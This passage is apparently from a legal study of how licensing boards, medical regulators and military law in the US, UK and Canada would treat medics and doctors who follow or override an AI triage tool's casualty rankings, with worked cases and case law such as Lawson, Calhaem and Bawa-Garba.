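A battlefield death may never get the review that leads to an entry. The Navy's definition of a "sentinel event", which calls for immediate investigation, excludes harm that comes primarily from the natural course of the patient's condition. An officer could therefore exclude the death in the worked case by deciding that the soldier died of his wounds. But the Defense Health Agency's procedures require medical staff to examine each active-duty death for a possible adverse event, which can include a failure to give care as well as the wrong care. Because the soldier bled while waiting sixth in line, his death should at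 least raise the question of whether such a failure occurred.

Reporting has also been patchy. *Military Health Care* (2026), by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that in fiscal year 2024 the Army's safety reporting system covered operational settings in only one region, from the Middle East to Central and South Asia. An updated system, due in April 2026, was to include every operational location then identified. As of March 2026, neither the Army nor the Air Force had issued updated policies for quality reviews in the field, although their officials said they generally follow the agency's procedures. The Navy had issued its own policies, which largely match those procedures.

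Under those procedures, a full review of an active-duty death runs as follows:

1. Staff tell the leadership within 24 hours and secure the evidence, including recordings from monitoring devices. A tablet's log of what it displayed, and when, would be an obvious thing to keep.
2. Two separate inquiries begin. One looks for causes in systems and processes, which is where a faulty ranking belongs. The other identifies every "significantly involved provider", and a clinical peer judges whether each of them met the standard of care.
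3. If the peer finds that a provider met the standard, a civilian reviewer outside the Defense Department checks that finding.
4. If either reviewer finds that a provider fell short, a panel of senior clinicians takes up the case. It presumes that the poor care caused or contributed to the death unless the evidence clearly establishes that it did not.
5. The agency's director or a service's surgeon general decides whether to report the provider to the data bank and the licensing state.

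Because of the presumption in the fourth step, doubt about whether earlier treatment would have saved the soldier counts against the medic here, though it would help him in a homicide trial.

If the deciding official has reached no final decision within 180 days of the death (or of the date someone first identified it as an adverse event, if later), he must immediately report every significantly involved provider to the data bank, unless a senior Pentagon health official grants an exception. If the review later clears a provider, he corrects the entry. A medic who did nothing wrong can therefore end up in the data bank because the review was slow, and unfamiliar software seems rather likely to slow it. The agency treats these reports as separate from adverse actions against a provider, so the usual due-process procedures do not apply to the decision to report.

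### Losing privileges

The forces can suspend a provider before the case is decided. The Navy Bureau of Medicine and Surgery's *Clinical Adverse Actions and Health Care Related Misconduct* (2025) sets out the procedure for Navy and Marine Corps personnel outside the agency's hospitals. A privileging authority who suspects incompetence or misconduct can remove a doctor from practice immediately if patient safety requires it. An impartial peer then investigates, and the doctor can respond to a redacted copy of the report. A committee of clinicians makes a recommendation, and the privileging authority proposes a decision. The doctor may ask for a hearing before a panel of peers and appeal to the head of Navy medicine.

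The medic may get all his privileges back, work under supervision, or lose some or all of his privileges for good. He cannot avoid the process by resigning or transferring. If the initial concern suggests no significant risk to patients, he can keep working while being monitored, and the monitoring does not count as an adverse action.

The forces report a suspension of privileges to the data bank and the licensing state if it lasts more than 30 days, even if the investigation is still open. An enlisted medic has no privileges, but the same process can restrict or end his clinical practice. The forces need not report his suspension, though the Navy does report a final restriction to the relevant licensing or regulatory agency. Since October 2025, a provider's privileges have been valid throughout the military health system, so a doctor no longer has to obtain new ones for a field hospital.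 The loss of privileges presumably applies throughout the system too.

The Defense Health Agency says this process is "not a disciplinary tool". Its purpose is to protect patients, and a commander who wants to punish someone must use military discipline instead. The distinction may make little practical difference to a suspended doctor.

A state board that receives a report makes its own decision. In its *AI Policy* (2025), the New Mexico Medical Board warns that failing to understand or oversee AI properly could count as unprofessional conduct. The sanctions it lists are letters of concern, reprimands, fines, compulsory retraining, and suspension or revocation of the licence. The board decides case by case.

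### A case before the General Medical Council

The Medical Act 1983 lists several grounds on which a doctor's fitness to practise may be impaired. Misconduct and deficient professional performance are the two relevant to triage. The High Court explained the difference in *Calhaem v GMC* (2007). Ordinary negligence is not misconduct, but a particularly serious negligent act can be, although one such act is less likely to qualify than several. Deficient performance means an unacceptably low standard, which the GMC must normally show from a fair sample of the doctor's work, and a single mistake will rarely be enough.

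Triage tablets could make that sample much easier to collect. A log might show that a doctor had accepted 200 rankings in a row, each within two seconds. Investigators would then have a timed record of the doctor's decisions, which they rarely have for decisions made in the field, though it would not prove that any ranking was wrong.

After a complaint, GMC staff decide whether to investigate. Two case examiners, one medical and one lay, then consider whether there is a realistic prospect of proving that the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired. They can close the case, issue a warning, agree restrictions with the doctor, or refer him to a medical practitioners tribunal. In the meantime, an interim orders tribunal can suspend him or restrict his work if the risk seems serious.

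The full tribunal finds the facts on the balance of probabilities, then asks whether the doctor's fitness is impaired now. A doctor who has understood and corrected his mistake, even a serious one, may therefore avoid any sanction. If he is still a risk, or if public confidence requires action, the tribunal can impose conditions, suspend him for up to a year or erase his name from the register.

The tribunal can also take into account failures by other people and equipment. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, made serious errors in treating a six-year-old boy with sepsis, who died in a Leicester hospital in 2011. The ward was short of senior staff, and a computer failure had delayed blood results. After her conviction for manslaughter, a tribunal suspended her for 12 months. The GMC persuaded the High Court to strike her off instead, but in 2018 the Court of Appeal restored the suspension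 and held that the tribunal could consider the wider failings. A medic who relied on wrong information from his tablet could use the same argument to seek a lighter sanction, but it would not erase the finding that he had failed his patient.

### What regulators expect of doctors who use AI

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license US doctors, published its main guidance on AI, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, in April 2024. Under this guidance, physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and should answer for any harm. How accountable a board holds them depends on the tool's risk, and scrutiny should increase as the tool's functions come closer to the practice of medicine. Ranking wounded people for treatment is surely near the top of that scale.

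A physician who follows the AI's advice should be ready to give a reason. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the advice should record the reasons and be ready to defend them if the patient suffers. The FSMB adds that the reason for disagreeing should generally be that the advice would not have met the standard of care.

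This last rule gives the machine's advice too much weight. Under the *Bolam* test, two different orders of treatment can both be acceptable. But a doctor who prefers his own reasonable order to the machine's equally reasonable one could not honestly call the machine's advice substandard. If a board applied the FSMB's wording strictly, he would have to follow the machine whenever its ranking was merely defensible. The word "generally" allows exceptions, and boards ought to make them in triage cases.

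Other regulators take much the same position. The Oregon Medical Board's *Artificial Augmented Intelligence* confirms that the board will continue to hold licensees responsible for the care they provide. The GMC applies its ordinary professional standards to AI and regards doctors as responsible for the decisions they make with it. The World Medical Association, which represents national medical associations, adopted a statement in October 2025 calling for a physician to remain "in the loop". In the field, the person in the loop may be an enlisted medic whose nearest physician is an hour away and out of radio contact.

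Some of the FSMB's other advice is meant for clinics. The FSMB wants physicians to obtain a patient's consent before using an AI tool in his care. A medic with eight casualties, at least one of whom may be unconscious, cannot do that.

### When nobody can inspect the reasoning

The Federation of State Medical Boards accepts that some useful algorithms are too complex for anyone to follow step by step and does not want to ban them. It still expects the physician to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its output and to explain why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care.

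The second half of this demand is fair. Without knowing how the software works, a medic can still explain that he examined the soldier and found nothing to contradict the ranking. The first half is more doubtful, because a medic who cannot see how the tool produced a ranking can only guess. He may well guess that it relied on the pulse when it relied on posture. A plausible guess might impress a disciplinary panel, but it does not protect patients.

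Doctors already use treatments whose workings they do not fully understand. Psychiatrists, for example, prescribed lithium for decades without an agreed account of how it stabilises mood. They could do so responsibly because trials had shown what it did and at what dose it became dangerous. The equivalent for a triage tool would be evidence of how often it puts casualties in the wrong category and which kinds of casualty it tends to miss. The FSMB asks hospitals and others who select AI tools to give physicians training and performance reports. Without such reports, a medic can answer for his own checks but not for the tool's reliability.

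The FSMB's reasoning also assumes that the physician has a choice, since it holds that one who "chooses to use AI" accepts responsibility for responding properly to its recommendations. An army medic may have had no choice. If his commander issued the tablet and his instructors told him that it worked, the case for holding him responsible for its hidden errors is weak. He is still responsible for what he does when a patient plainly does not fit the tablet's ranking.

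Clinicians remain responsible, but less broadly than the FSMB's sentence about "any harms" suggests. A licensing board can't punish a doctor for harm alone. It must also find something like incompetence or unprofessional conduct.

### Utah's different approach

In a 2026 pilot in Utah, an AI renews patients' existing prescriptions. Physicians review an initial batch of renewals in each class of drug, after which oversight loosens and no doctor makes the individual decision.

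After the first stage, there may be no physician whose judgement on a particular renewal a board could examine. A board could still ask whether the physicians who reviewed the initial batch ignored a pattern of errors, but that would hold them responsible for supervising a system rather than for a patient.

Doctors and campaigners have objected to the renewal scheme. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), which 11 organisations signed in July, notes that Utah's Medical Licensing Board had called for the pilot to be suspended, but the state's AI office pressed ahead. The FSMB had already set up a working group in May to draft recommendations on clinical AI, particularly tools that work with little or no direct supervision by a physician (FSMB, 2026).

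A triage tablet is formally under tighter human control than Utah's renewal software, because a medic acts on every ranking himself. But he may have ten seconds to decide, and his patient may die within the hour, while a mistaken renewal usually leaves more time to correct it. One clear advantage of Utah's staged approach is that physicians check the software's early decisions before oversight loosens. Armies could do something similar by having trauma surgeons review the first few hundred rankings from exercises and then from operations. This would give medics and licensing boards some of the performance evidence they now lack.

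### Is medical ethics the same in war?

The World Medical Association holds that medical ethics is the same in armed conflict as in peacetime. The International Committee of the Red Cross and several health care organisations, including the International Committee of Military Medicine, endorsed a similar principle in 2015. The principle is mainly meant to stop governments from using war as an excuse to enlist doctors in abuse or deny treatment to enemies.

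Critics think the World Medical Association's view misdescribes military medicine. The political scientist Michael Gross argues in *Bioethics and Armed Conflict* (2006) that armies maintain medical services partly to keep soldiers fighting, and that military necessity can outweigh duties that a civilian doctor owes to an individual patient. A standard example comes from the anaesthetist Henry Beecher. By his account, the US Army in North Africa in 1943 gave scarce penicillin to soldiers with gonorrhoea before soldiers with infected wounds, because the first group could return to the front sooner. Gross's view could justify that choice, which is hard to defend on the Association's view.

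Separating principles from circumstances resolves part of the dispute. A single principle, to do the most good with the staff and supplies available, can require very different care on a hillside and in a quiet city hospital. The remaining disagreement is about non-medical reasons for treating someone first, such as a soldier's usefulness to his unit. A licensing board that accepts the principle should consider a doctor's claim that he was under fire, but it should not accept the army's need for a soldier as a justification for treating him first.

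Boards have occasionally judged conduct in war. Baha Mousa, an Iraqi hotel receptionist, died in British army custody in Basra in 2003 with 93 injuries. Derek Keilloh, the regiment's medical officer, had tried to resuscitate him and later maintained that he had seen only dried blood around Mousa's nose. In 2012 a tribunal struck Keilloh off after finding that he had been dishonest about the injuries and had failed to protect other detainees. It did not fault his attempt to save Mousa's life. American authorities have been more reluctant. In 2010 New York's discipline office declined to investigate an army psychologist over interrogations at Guantánamo because, it said, his work there was not the practice of psychology. A doctor who had sorted the wounded could not rely on that reasoning, since triage is plainly medical work.

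### The medic in the worked case

In Version 1, where nothing visible contradicted the ranking, a peer reviewer should find that the medic met the standard of care, and the civilian reviewer should agree. A GMC case would probably end at the case examiner stage or earlier. The American medic still risks a temporary entry in the data bank if the review takes more than 180 days.

Version 2 is more dangerous for him, because the soldier was pale and confused and his pulse was rising. If the medic had a free moment to look and did not, a reviewer could well find that he fell below the standard, and the presumption about causation would then make a data bank report likely. Even so, a doctor would rarely lose his licence over one lapse in a chaotic half hour. In the United States, monitoring or retraining is more plausible. In Britain, after *Calhaem*, the GMC would struggle to show deficient performance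 from one patient, and would need a very serious failure to show misconduct. A doctor who ignored two soldiers shouting for help, or who later altered his notes, might meet that test. Keilloh's case suggests that the dishonesty would do him more harm than the original mistake.

An enlisted medic in Version 2 could lose his authorisation to treat patients, or his certificate if he has one. Reviewers should also ask what his supervising physician taught him about the tablet. If the physician taught him to trust it, the physician may bear more responsibility than the medic.

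In Version 4, the medic overrode a correct ranking. A reviewer will see from the log that the machine was right, and may find it hard to put that aside. He should judge the override on what the medic could have known at the time. If the soldier looked well while another man was bleeding heavily from the thigh, treating the bleeding man first was reasonable, and a short entry on the casualty card giving that reason would probably be enough to justify the override. An override is much harder to defend if the medic had no reason for it beyond a general distrust of computers.

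## When does following or overriding the machine breach military duty?

An enlisted medic without a professional licence is still subject to military law, as is the doctor who supervises him. In the American forces, the most likely charge after a careless triage decision is dereliction of duty. The basic offence does not require intent to harm or a death.

### What dereliction consists of

Article 92(3) of the UCMJ makes it a crime to be derelict in one's duties but does not define the term. The definition is in the Manual for Courts-Martial, the president's rules for American military trials. Under the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's *Punitive Articles*, the part of the Manual that covers offences, a prosecutor must prove that:

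1. the accused had certain duties
2. he knew of them, or reasonably should have known
3. he failed to perform them, wilfully or through neglect, or performed them with culpable inefficiency

Lawyers call "should have known" constructive knowledge. A medic who slept through the briefing on the tablet can still be guilty if he ought to have known what his unit expected of him. A prosecutor can show this with training manuals, the customs of the service, testimony from people who have held similar posts, or even academic literature. (It would take a bold prosecutor to argue that a 20-year-old medic should have read the research on automation bias.)

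"Wilfully" here means intentionally, with no mention of recklessness. Neglect means simple negligence, and culpable inefficiency means performing a duty inefficiently without a good excuse.

The Manual exempts ineptitude from dereliction. For example, if a recruit tries hard throughout rifle training but still fails to qualify, his superiors may not charge him under the article or otherwise punish him. A medic who crouches beside the pale soldier, asks him a question and mistakes his confusion for fear has a good claim to this exemption, but one who never looks up from the tablet has none. It is harder to classify a medic who looked, felt uneasy and was reassured by the tablet. The experiments on automation bias suggest that capable people do this even after training, which makes it look more like a limit of ability than a lack of effort. But a court-martial might think that a medic who felt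 uneasy should have taken ten seconds to feel a pulse.

If the dereliction resulted in death or grievous bodily harm, the prosecutor can add that result as a fourth element, which raises the maximum punishment. The prosecutor need not prove that the medic meant to cause the death, but must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the dereliction caused it. This is difficult when the casualty was bleeding inside his abdomen far from a surgeon. If the prosecutor cannot prove causation, the court can still convict the medic of the basic offence.

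| Form of dereliction | Maximum confinement | Maximum loss of pay | Punitive discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect or culpable inefficiency | 3 months | Two-thirds for 3 months | None |
| The same, resulting in death or grievous bodily harm | 18 months | All | Bad-conduct |
| Wilful | 6 months | All | Bad-conduct |
| Wilful, resulting in death or grievous bodily harm | 2 years | All | Dishonourable |

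The 2024 edition of the Manual is current. The president amended parts of it in December 2024 by an order published in the Federal Register as *2024 Amendments to the Manual for Courts Martial, United States* (2024). A year later, The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a National Institute of Military Justice guide for lawyers, still listed the same maximum punishments for Article 92.

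### The lieutenant who left a man in the desert

The leading case on negligent dereliction is *United States v. Lawson* (1993), decided by the highest American military court in an opinion by Chief Judge Sullivan. During an exercise in August 1988, a Marine battalion was preparing to drive across the California desert at night. First Lieutenant Lawson had to post guides at four road junctions, in pairs and on the route, and give a list of their names to his superior, Captain Edwards. The battalion commander had stressed the need to account for everyone because of the harsh conditions.

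Lawson set out two men short and without a list. He was unsure where the first checkpoint was and dropped Lance Corporals Key and Rother in the wrong place. He then had second thoughts and took Key to the right one, leaving Rother alone by a rock about 200 yards off the main road and 400 yards from the checkpoint. When Key and another lance corporal warned him that guides were supposed to be posted in pairs, he reminded them that he was senior. He did not write down Rother's name or position.

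The Marines who collected the guides afterwards did not pick Rother up. Lawson did not reveal that he had split the pair until Rother's company commander confronted him, more than 40 hours after Lawson had posted them. Rother died of exposure, and his body lay in the desert until early December.

Nobody charged Lawson with killing Rother. A court-martial convicted him of dereliction of duty over the split pair, the position off the route and the missing list, and of failing to obey Edwards's order to provide the list. It sentenced him to dismissal, four months' confinement and the loss of all pay, and the officer who reviewed the sentence cut the confinement to 49 days. The sentence also covered several unrelated offences, including drunk driving, so it is a poor guide to what a careless medic might get.

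On appeal, Lawson argued that a court should not convict an officer for a professional judgement unless the officer had been grossly negligent. The court rejected all three of his arguments.

He argued that older naval law had punished "culpable inefficiency", which he equated with gross negligence. Sullivan replied that Congress had chosen a new word, "derelict", broad enough to also cover simple neglect, which the Army was already punishing.

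Lawson also compared himself to a defence lawyer, whose tactical choices an appeal court presumes to be competent. Sullivan thought the comparison failed because those appeals concern whether the defendant had a fair trial, not whether to punish the lawyer. Defence lawyers also have a constitutionally protected independence that officers lack.

Finally, Lawson argued that earlier cases had involved simple tasks, whereas his had required difficult decisions in unforeseen conditions. The court held that the simple negligence standard applies whatever the duty and whoever has to perform it. But it said the factfinder must consider the duty's nature and complexity. It added that if officers deserve a more lenient standard, Congress can provide one.

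Twenty-five years later, the court reconsidered the standard in *United States v. Blanks* (Ohlson, 2018). A court-martial had convicted an airman of negligently failing to give his wife adequate financial support, and he asked the court to abandon negligence as a basis for dereliction. The court unanimously refused, citing decades of precedent, Congress's failure to object, and commanders' need to enforce the performance of duty.

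Ohlson also relied on the offence's limited punishment, which he gave as three months' confinement. That reason is weaker where someone has died. The Joint Service Committee on Military Justice had already published a version of Article 92 in June 2015 with the 18-month maximum and possible bad-conduct discharge for negligent dereliction resulting in death. A medic's lawyer could fairly argue that *Blanks* did not consider such a case, but would probably still lose because the court's other reasons apply just as well.

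### What *Lawson* means for a medic

A medic cannot escape a dereliction charge merely by saying that triage calls for professional judgement. But he can use its difficulty in his defence, since eight casualties, poor light and gunfire all affect how much care was reasonable. The court-martial that convicted Lawson also heard evidence about how stressful and fast-moving the exercise was.

Lawson's duties were much simpler than a medic's, though. Anyone could tell whether he had posted two men together and made a list. A medic's basic duty is to treat the most urgent casualties first, which requires judgement, and experienced medics may disagree about which casualties are most urgent. A court-martial should therefore find it harder to convict a medic over a debatable choice of whom to treat first than to convict an officer over a missing list.

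Procedures for using a triage tool could narrow that difference. Suppose a unit requires medics to take every casualty's pulse before accepting a ranking, repeat the check every ten minutes, and record a reason for every override. Each rule may be sensible, but together they turn parts of a medical judgement into duties as easy to check as Lawson's. A medic might then make a defensible choice about whom to treat and still be derelict because he didn't record his reason for overriding the tool.

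The wording of the duty may also affect how much fault the prosecutor must prove. The simple-negligence standard in *Lawson* strictly concerns failing to perform a duty, while "culpable inefficiency" describes performing it badly. The court had suggested in an earlier case that the two need not differ much, and Sullivan did not settle the point. A medic's lawyer would therefore prefer a broad duty "to triage the casualties", which the medic performed, however badly, while the prosecutor would prefer a duty "to check each casualty before accepting the ranking", which the medic did not perform at all.

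### Where a duty to use or check the tool could come from

Under the Manual, a duty can come from a treaty, a statute, a regulation, a lawful order, a standard operating procedure or a custom of the service. A medic who carries a triage tablet therefore has a duty to use it only if someone requires its use or its use has become an established custom.

A duty to use the tool will probably come from a regulation or a unit's procedures. A general regulation that gives only guidelines may not be enforceable as an order under Article 92(1), so a rule that "medics should consider the ranking" is a weak basis for a prosecution. But custom could create a duty if every medic in a brigade consulted the tablet for several years and instructors taught this as the normal first step.

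A duty to check the patient hardly needs new rules. Medics are already taught to examine and reassess casualties, and it would be odd if an algorithm's ranking cancelled that duty unless someone had said so. The difficulty is deciding how much checking was possible in the time available.

A duty to report faults is easy to overlook. Suppose that in an exercise a tablet gives a dying casualty the lowest priority, and a medic notices the error and treats the casualty correctly but tells nobody in charge. If unit procedures require him to report malfunctions, he may be derelict in his duty. It would be much harder to prove that his silence caused a death months later, when another medic used the same software.

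### Is an order to follow the ranking lawful?

The tablet cannot issue a military order, because Article 92(2) concerns orders from members of the armed forces. Only a commander can order medics to follow the ranking, and the military judge decides whether that order is lawful.

A judge would begin by presuming that an order to follow the machine's ranking is lawful, because it plainly concerns a military duty. A commander might have a good reason to give that order. If casualties do better on average when medics keep to the ranking, consistent use could save lives even though the ranking is sometimes wrong. The order would be lawful on almost any view if it let medics depart from the ranking when a casualty's condition clearly contradicts it.

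The lawfulness of an absolute order is more doubtful, but a risk of medical error does not by itself make the order unlawful. According to Lawfare, a legal website, American military law does not exactly define an unlawful order. Under the Manual, however, the presumption that orders are lawful does not cover a patently illegal one, such as an order to commit a crime. An order can also be unlawful because it contradicts a statute or the orders of a higher headquarters. If an Army regulation required medics to reassess casualties and adjust priorities, a battalion commander could not lawfully forbid it.

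An order to do whatever the tablet displays might also be challenged as vague, though the argument is not very strong. The Orders Project cites a 1983 case in which an Army appeal court held that an order to follow the instructions of one's sergeants lacked content. An order to follow the tablet has a similar weakness, because the commander does not know what he is ordering. But a medic who sees eight casualties ranked from first to last knows exactly what to do.

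### What disobedience risks

The charge depends on who gave the order and how. Article 90 covers wilful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer, but only when the officer directs a command at a particular person. Breaches of standing orders come under Article 92.

| What the medic disobeys | Article | Maximum confinement and discharge |
|---|---|---|
| A general order, for example from a general in command | 92(1) | 2 years, dishonourable |
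| Another standing order he knows about | 92(2) | 6 months, bad-conduct |
| A personal order from a sergeant | 91 | 1 year, bad-conduct |
| A personal order from a superior commissioned officer | 90 | 5 years, dishonourable; in time of war, death |

The sergeant's order and the officer's require intentional disobedience, while forgetting a standing order can be enough under Article 92. For a general order, the prosecutor need not even prove that the medic knew of it. (Nobody expects an execution over a triage tablet, but the wartime maximum remains in the statute.)

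If a lieutenant says over the radio "Treat them in the tablet's order," a medic who deliberately refuses faces up to five years' confinement. If the medic obeys without looking at anyone and a soldier dies, the maximum for negligent dereliction is 18 months. Maximums are a poor guide to actual sentences, but a medic who knew these two would have a reason to follow the tablet's order.

A good outcome is no defence, so the medic who ignores the order has still disobeyed it, even if he saves the bleeding soldier. But prosecuting him would make his commander look foolish, and that probably protects him more than anything in the Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ).

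Some limits do protect subordinates. A superior cannot issue an order solely to increase the punishment for an offence he expects a subordinate to commit. A court-martial also cannot convict someone for choosing between two conflicting orders if he could not obey both. A medic could use that defence if his general told him to reassess casualties constantly and his captain told him never to depart from the first ranking.

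### When obedience is an excuse

In a US court-martial, obedience to orders can be a defence to any offence. Obeying a lawful order justifies the act, while obeying an unlawful one excuses it unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. Superior orders have a narrower role in war crimes trials elsewhere.

This defence failed in the classic case of William Calley, an Army lieutenant who took part in killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968 and said he was following orders. The appeal court held in 1973 that anyone would have recognised an order to kill unresisting villagers as illegal. An order to treat eight casualties in a questionable sequence is very different, and few medics would recognise it as unlawful, even if it was.

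The Pentagon's Law of War Manual takes a similar approach. Troops must refuse clearly illegal orders, but they need not screen every order for legal problems, and their duty to refuse is limited when they are not competent to judge whether an order breaks a rule. An enlisted medic therefore has more room to trust an order than a trauma surgeon who can see that it makes no medical sense.

The defence of obedience to orders covers only what the order required. In *United States v. Smith* (2010), a dog handler who had frightened detainees at Abu Ghraib prison claimed that he had been acting on orders. The court found no evidence that anyone had ordered him to use the dogs in that way, so the defence was not available. Similarly, an order to treat casualties in the tablet's sequence does not require a medic to ignore two soldiers shouting at him or to keep a casualty who suddenly collapses off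 the evacuation helicopter. He must still respond to the soldiers and evacuate the casualty unless the order also forbids it.

### Medical ethics as a reason to refuse

Under the U.S. Manual for Courts-Martial, conscience, religion and personal philosophy do not excuse disobeying a lawful order. In the 1995 case of Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an Army doctor who refused to serve in the Gulf War, the court said that the duty to disobey applies only to orders to commit manifestly criminal acts.

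In an earlier case, in 1967, the Army court-martialled Howard Levy, a dermatologist who had refused to train Special Forces medics, partly because he thought the training would violate medical ethics. He received three years' confinement for the refusal and for statements against the Vietnam War.

The armed forces have sometimes been more lenient in practice. In 2014 a Navy nurse at Guantánamo refused to keep force-feeding detainees on hunger strike. The Navy did not court-martial him. It considered discharging him but dropped the case the next year.

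International law gives medical staff more protection. Under Article 16 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty on international armed conflicts that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states may not compel people engaged in medical activities to act against medical ethics, or to refrain from acts that medical ethics requires. They also may not punish anyone for medical activities compatible with medical ethics, whoever the patient is.

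More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Britain, Canada, Ukraine and Russia. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran are not parties either. The International Committee of the Red Cross also regards the rule as customary law, which would bind these states too, but an American medic would be unwise to rely on that view at a court-martial.

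Article 16 becomes relevant when an order compels a British or Canadian medic to pass over someone he can see is dying, with no medical reason for doing so. It would not let him reject a triage tool merely because he dislikes algorithms, since doctors ordinarily use fallible triage methods and medical ethics does not require each doctor to use his own method. It probably does not protect a careless override either, because medical ethics requires more than good intentions.

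### Britain and Canada

Britain's equivalent of dereliction is in section 15 of the Armed Forces Act 2006. A member of the forces commits an offence by failing, without reasonable excuse, to perform a duty, or by performing any duty negligently. The maximum sentence is two years' imprisonment. The section does not require gross negligence, so Lawson would have had no better argument under British law. Intentionally or recklessly disobeying a lawful command carries up to ten years, and contravening a standing order carries up to two.

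A British trial from 2018 shows how a defendant can benefit from his unit's failings. Three reservists died after a special forces selection march in the Brecon Beacons in the heat of July 2013. Prosecutors charged two soldiers who helped run the march with performing their duty negligently. The judge ruled that they had no case to answer and attributed their shortcomings to a systemic failure in the unit. A medic whose army had never explained what his tablet could miss would have a similar defence.

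Canada is more lenient towards the accused. Under section 124 of its National Defence Act, a person who negligently performs a military duty faces dismissal with disgrace or a lesser punishment, such as imprisonment for less than two years. In *R. v. Brocklebank* (1996), which concerned a soldier on guard while others tortured a Somali teenager to death, the Court Martial Appeal Court held that the offence requires a marked departure from the expected standard of care. It also held that a military duty must come from a statute, a regulation, a superior's order, or a rule from the government or the chief of the defence staff.

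Both parts of *Brocklebank* would help a medic. Neither an ordinary lapse of attention nor a habit picked up from other medics is enough for a conviction. Canada has come close to the standard Lawson wanted, and its armed forces do not seem to have become ungovernable as a result.

### Punishment without a trial

Most military failures never reach a court-martial. After an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but court-martialled none of them. The punishments included reprimands, removal from command and retraining. A medic who failed one casualty is unlikely to be punished more harshly.

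Article 15 of the UCMJ lets a commander punish minor offences without a court-martial. This non-judicial punishment does not count as a criminal conviction. A sufficiently senior commander can give an enlisted medic up to 45 days' extra duty, take half his pay for two months and reduce him in rank. An officer cannot lose rank this way, but a reprimand may end his chances of promotion. Unless he is serving aboard a ship, the accused can usually refuse the punishment and demand a court-martial, but many accept it because a conviction would be worse.

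An offence is ordinarily minor if its maximum punishment includes no more than a year's confinement and no dishonourable discharge. Negligent dereliction resulting in death carries up to 18 months' confinement, but the basic offence is within the limit. A commander who doubts that earlier treatment would have saved the soldier can therefore leave the death out of the charge and deal with the neglect himself.

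Administrative measures require even less. A commander can reprimand a medic, give him a poor evaluation, send him for retraining, move him to other work or begin proceedings to discharge him. These are not formally punishments, so the exemption for ineptitude does not prevent them. That seems right, since an army should be able to stop an incompetent medic from treating people without convicting him of a crime.

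The commander will need his own investigation because federal law keeps medical quality-assurance records confidential and largely out of court, so he generally cannot base a prosecution on the peer review that follows a death. He can use the tablet's log if the tablet created it in ordinary use.

When a case goes to trial, the accused may be convicted only of dereliction after more serious charges are dropped. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy first charged the captain with negligent homicide, then accepted his guilty plea to dereliction. A chief petty officer also pleaded guilty to dereliction, for failing to train sailors properly on the ship's touchscreen steering controls, and lost a rank. He had received little training on the controls himself. A sergeant who teaches medics to use a triage tablet could easily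 end up in the same position.

Britain and Canada also have alternatives to trial. A British commanding officer can deal with negligent performance of duty at a summary hearing and detain a soldier for up to 28 days, or 90 with higher approval. The soldier can choose a court martial instead. Canada's summary hearings for minor breaches have used the balance of probabilities since 2022 and can no longer end in detention.

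### Three versions of the worked case

In Version 2, the soldier was pale and confused, and his pulse was rising. The medic had a duty to assess his casualties, and his training covered these signs, so a prosecutor could easily prove the first two elements. The third depends on what the medic was doing at the time. If he was treating another man's wound, he was probably not negligent. If he had a quiet minute and spent it reading the tablet, a court-martial could convict him of dereliction, although non-judicial punishment or retraining is more likely. In Canada, a single failure to check the soldier during a busy half hour would probably not be a marked departure.

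The medic in Version 3 had a standing order to follow the ranking. If nothing visible contradicted the ranking, his obedience is a complete defence. If the soldier showed the signs in Version 2, the medic's defence depends on the order's exact wording. If it told him to follow the ranking unless a casualty's condition contradicted it, he was required to depart from the ranking and cannot use the order as an excuse. If it allowed no exceptions, he has a strong defence for treating the soldier sixth, but a weaker one for failing to tell anyone that the man was getting worse.

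In Version 4, the tool ranked the soldier first, and the medic overrode it. If no order required him to follow the ranking, overriding it was not in itself a breach of duty, and whether he was negligent depends on what he could see at the time. But if the absolute order from Version 3 was also in force, he knew of the order and deliberately departed from it, so a prosecutor could charge him with disobedience, or even with wilful dereliction resulting in death. The latter carries a maximum of two years, against 18 months for a medic who carelessly followed a wrong ranking and lost a patient. A medic who examined all eight casualties and made an honest mistake would therefore face a higher maximum sentence than one who followed the ranking without examining anyone.

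## When is a death after machine advice manslaughter or negligent homicide?

To convict a medic of homicide under either American military law or English law, a prosecutor must prove that the medic's fault caused the soldier's death. A basic charge of dereliction does not require that proof. The two legal systems differ on how serious the fault must be for a homicide conviction.

### Three offences

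Under Article 119 of the UCMJ (*10 U.S.C. § 919*), a service member commits involuntary manslaughter by unlawfully killing someone through culpable negligence, without intending to kill or cause great bodily harm. The 1969 Manual for Courts-Martial defined culpable negligence as carelessness accompanied by a culpable disregard for the foreseeable consequences to others. One of its examples was pointing a pistol at someone as a joke and pulling the trigger, believing this to be harmless but without taking reasonable precautions to make sure.

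The pistol example counts against a medic who says he honestly believed the tablet, because honest belief did not excuse the joker. But the joker had nothing more urgent to do than check the pistol, while a medic who stops to check one casualty may be neglecting another.

Negligent homicide requires only simple negligence. It comes under Article 134, a general article that punishes conduct harmful to discipline or to the reputation of the armed forces. The article's text does not mention negligent homicide, so in *United States v. Kick* (1979) a convicted soldier argued before the United States Court of Military Appeals that no such offence existed. He pointed out that civilian courts generally required more than simple negligence, and that Congress had dealt with homicide in Articles 118 and 119 without including negligent homicide.

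The majority disagreed because courts-martial had punished negligent homicide before the UCMJ existed, and Congress had not abolished the offense when amending the Code in 1968. The majority also endorsed an earlier court's argument that soldiers' carelessness is unusually dangerous because they routinely handle weapons, explosives, aircraft and vehicles. Judge Perry argued in dissent that Congress had covered every other degree of homicide, so it had presumably left this one out on purpose.

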